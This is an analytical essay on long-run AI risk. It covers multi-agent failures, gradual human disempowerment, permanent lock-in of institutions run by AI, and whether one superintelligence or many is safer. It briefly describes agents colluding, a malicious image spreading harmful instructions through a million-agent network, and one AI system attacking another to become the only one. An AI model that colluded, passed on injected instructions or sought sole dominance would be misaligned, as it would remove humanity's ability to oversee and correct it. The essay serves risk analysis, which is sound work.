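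| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

These risks illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates. Both societies would probably survive the first decade, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart in that time.

The risk needn't stay constant. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 82%. A society might also reach a permanently safe state first. If each year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of permanent safety, the catastrophe comes first a third of the time, and there is a 95% chance that one of them happens within a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue more generally in *AGI and Lock-in* that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, societies should eventually end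 up in one. That state could be good or bad.

### What each test adds to the estimate

Suppose AI developers follow a safety practice that lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is about 90% if they keep to the practice, but only about 44% if they abandon it after 20 years.

Equilibrium and invasion tests help show whether developers will abandon the practice. If a developer could gain by dropping it alone, or if a newcomer without it would win customers from the others, the 90% figure is too optimistic. But these tests don't measure the risk itself, because developers can also be in a strict equilibrium in which nobody follows the practice.

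Now suppose the practice is secure, and the remaining danger is a shock that arrives about once in ten years. If one shock in 100 is too large to recover from, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If one in ten is too large, it is 1%. The yearly risk therefore depends directly on ecological resilience, which determines how large a shock the system can recover from. The speed of recovery from a small disturbance matters only when shocks come close together.

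Estimates of this kind can go badly wrong if failures are correlated. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five safeguards all fail in the same year, and each fails one year in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together one year in 100,000, and the chance of getting through a century is 99.9%. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a single event that disables all five, such as a flaw in a model they all use, that chance falls to 37%. Someone who searched for such a flaw could make that event more likely than past accidents suggest.

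The most direct evidence of safety would be a demonstration that the system stays in its safe set under every disturbance up to a certain size. The remaining risk would come from larger disturbances and from mistakes in the demonstration.

### Feedback, phase transitions and shared faults

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Seven factors can lead to these failures:

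- information that only some agents have
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that emerge only in the group
- weak security between agents

The notions of stability in earlier sections can detect many of these dangers, but each also has blind spots.

| Danger | What can detect it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
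| Feedback between agents | Small pushes to the whole group | Small pushes to one agent at a time |
| Phase transitions | Resilience to changed payoffs or settings | A single test under present conditions |
| Correlated failures | Resilience to shared shocks | Counting errors as if they were independent |
| Errors that build up | Whether the group stays in its safe set | Checking one step |
| Instructions that copy themselves | An invasion test | Nash equilibrium |
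| Collusion | Tests of joint changes | Nash equilibrium |

Feedback can do damage before anyone has time to react. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. According to later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues, high-frequency trading algorithms didn't cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. A pause in trading helped to break the feedback loop, and most prices recovered that afternoon, but a pause would help much less after an irreversible loss.

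In a phase transition, a gradual change in conditions produces an abrupt change in behaviour. In the stag hunt, this happens when the payoff for catching hares passes 4 and hunting the stag stops being an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which changing how much learning agents explore altered the number of equilibria and their stability. Repeated small-push tests can give some warning of such a change by detecting critical slowing down.

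When many agents run on a few models, they share those models' weaknesses, so correlated failures are likely. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models and introducing updates gradually. Gradual updates also limit the size of the shock. If a faulty version reaches 10% of agents before anyone notices, the rest may still recover.

Errors can also build up until they become serious. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and then answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce this decline, so someone checking a single rewrite might have seen nothing alarming.

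Copying can make a rare fault common even faster. The report describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at every step, it takes 20 steps to reach a million. An equilibrium test would miss this because the agents don't pass on the instructions to gain anything. An invasion test would detect it if researchers measured how fast the instructions spread.

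### Harm without a culprit

Other dangers develop slowly. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses "multipolar" for futures in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction, but no single person or system is the cause. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained in a comment (as tkgilbert) that a process is "agent-agnostic" when the structure of a market and the roles within it explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

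*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length an example that Critch and Stuart Russell gave in 2023. Companies automate to act faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually these companies get everything they need from one another. They no longer depend on human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. Replacing one company wouldn't help, because its successor would face the same competition.

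But it isn't obvious why companies that serve their owners would end up this way, since they should pay their profits to those owners, who could then buy food and shelter. Competition could still gradually weaken such companies, even if they kept paying their owners.

People can lose influence while becoming much richer. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other pays some of its profits to people and grows by 9%. After a century, the paying company's share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to 29%, but its yearly payments have grown more than 5,000-fold. If the growth rates were 100% and 90%, its share would fall to about 0.6%.

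Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In the example, this could happen if the price of land rose faster than the payments.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. They suggest the second reason may matter more. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it.

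If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power. Workers who are no longer needed can't gain much by striking, and they have less to spend. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

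They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings more automation and more profit. Remedies can have similar effects. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the core loop mathematically for one person who relies on an AI's advice.

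Kulveit and colleagues call the possible disempowerment of humanity "effectively irreversible", and its irreversibility is what would make it a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI isn't enough by itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Figures on how many tasks AI performs therefore can't show whether people are permanently disempowered without evidence of whether they could still change course.

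### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe includes feedback that speeds up the decline but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy may organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also expects results to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that is "global and permanent".

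An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of feedback matters. A firm that keeps people in its main roles earns 3. A firm that automates earns 4, minus whatever people cost it through strikes, boycotts, taxes and votes. Let x be the share of firms that still keep people, and suppose firms gradually copy whichever choice earns more.

| What people cost an automated firm | If 99% of firms keep people at first | If only 10% do |
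|---|---|---|
| 2x (influence comes from jobs) | Returns to 100% | Falls to 0 |
| 4(1 − x) (resistance grows with losses) | Settles at 75% | Recovers to 75% |
| 8x(1 − x) (resistance needs both losses and influence) | Settles at 85% | Falls to 0 |

The top row resembles the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Once more than half of firms have automated, people can no longer make automation unprofitable, so the remaining firms follow. In the middle row, people always regain their influence by resisting, as Jedlička's objection suggests they might. The bottom row combines the two, so people can resist effectively while they still have some influence, but they can't recover once it falls below about 15%.

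The bottom row also contains a phase transition. If better automation slowly raises an automated firm's earnings before these costs from 4 to 5, the share of firms that keep people falls from 85% to 50%. Any further improvement removes the resting point, and every firm eventually automates. Even if earnings later fell back to 4, people would not regain their roles.

Jedlička is right that an argument that includes only reinforcing feedback can't establish where the process ends. But his historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI might remove that need. He acknowledges that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. The bottom of the three rows therefore seems closest to what both sides know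 about resistance, but nobody has measured where its boundary would be in a real economy.

Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that some of the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of powerful AI. A conflict between its supporters and opponents might prevent disempowerment and still do great harm.

### How a state could be made to last

Past governments have fallen much sooner than their founders hoped. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues group the reasons for such failures into foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and rebellion from within. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all four. By AGI they mean AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

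An institution could record its goals digitally, correct copying errors and store copies in many places. It could replace officials and soldiers, who might refuse orders, with AI systems that don't age. If those systems' goals began to drift, it could restart earlier versions and use them to judge difficult cases. It could also take a majority vote among many systems, though that wouldn't correct a flaw they all shared.

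The institution would also have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could do this if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. It could then watch for people building powerful weapons or rival institutions and stop them.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. To have a 90% chance of lasting even one million years, it would have to keep its yearly chance of failure to about one in ten million. They are confident that it could preserve information and fend off rivals, but less sure that it could keep AI systems faithful to its goals, which is still an unsolved problem. They argue that such an institution is possible but leave open how likely it is.

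Some things may be worth making permanent, such as basic human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The safe set would then be invariant under hostile disturbances, but people could still revise what counts as safe. The same methods could protect a dictatorship, and any mistake in its values would then last as long as the dictatorship.

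This might not happen at any clear moment. An institution could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life to centuries. People who expected to correct its goals later might find that each extension had made this harder.

### One powerful system or many?

This danger is one reason to prefer many powerful AI systems to one. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human welfare. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a single 10% chance of a good result. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned. Even if most are not, people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

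Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer than one. They acknowledge that long wars between the systems could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on one system might be better.

How likely war must be before a single system is safer than many depends on the period. Suppose there are 20 systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%, compared with 10% for a single system. Assume, generously, that one aligned system among the 20 is enough to protect people unless a war destroys everything, and that an aligned system on its own would face no further risk. Many systems then give humanity the better chance over a century if the yearly risk of such a war is below about 2.1%. Over 500 years, the yearly risk has to be below about 0.43%, because the risk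 of war recurs every year while the risk that a single system is misaligned is taken only once.

Better alignment weakens the case for having many systems instead of one. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, many systems are safer than one over a century only if the risk of war is below about 0.1% a year.

The benefit of having many systems also disappears if all 20 are copies of one model. There is then a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none are, the same odds as with a single system, but with an added risk of war. Twenty companies using the same model may therefore provide much less protection than you would expect from their number.

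A world with many systems might not stay that way, either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an attack by the first powerful system on the second. In their simplest model, the attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Lag time is how far the second system's development is behind the first's. Suppose that an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. The second system's defence is ready after about 18 days, and with the uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, the first system has only about a 0.3% chance of ending up alone. If an attack takes about 6 days and the lag is 60, the first system is almost certain to end up alone. The time the systems take to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that attacks will probably be quicker than defences and that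 the lag will probably be longer than the attack, so the outcome they consider safer may be the less likely one.

Supporters of having many systems rely mainly on equilibrium and resilience. In Zuckerberg's balance of power, agents check one another, so none can profit by turning on the rest, and if one fails, the others can contain the damage. The attack model tests that claim against a large, deliberate shock, which an equilibrium test leaves out.

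The argument for a single dominant system is that it could keep the world inside a safe set. It could prevent anyone from using a weapon that must never be used, whereas a balance of power has to hold every year. But the argument holds only if the system's goals are good at the start or open to correction later, since nobody else would be strong enough to force a change.

Several powers might instead agree on a few limits and leave everything else to competition. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals who could give AI systems any goal they chose might jointly build some to enforce a compromise. That could reduce the yearly risk of war without letting one side's values determine the future. But all the parties would then depend on the same enforcement systems, so a flaw in those systems would expose every party at once.
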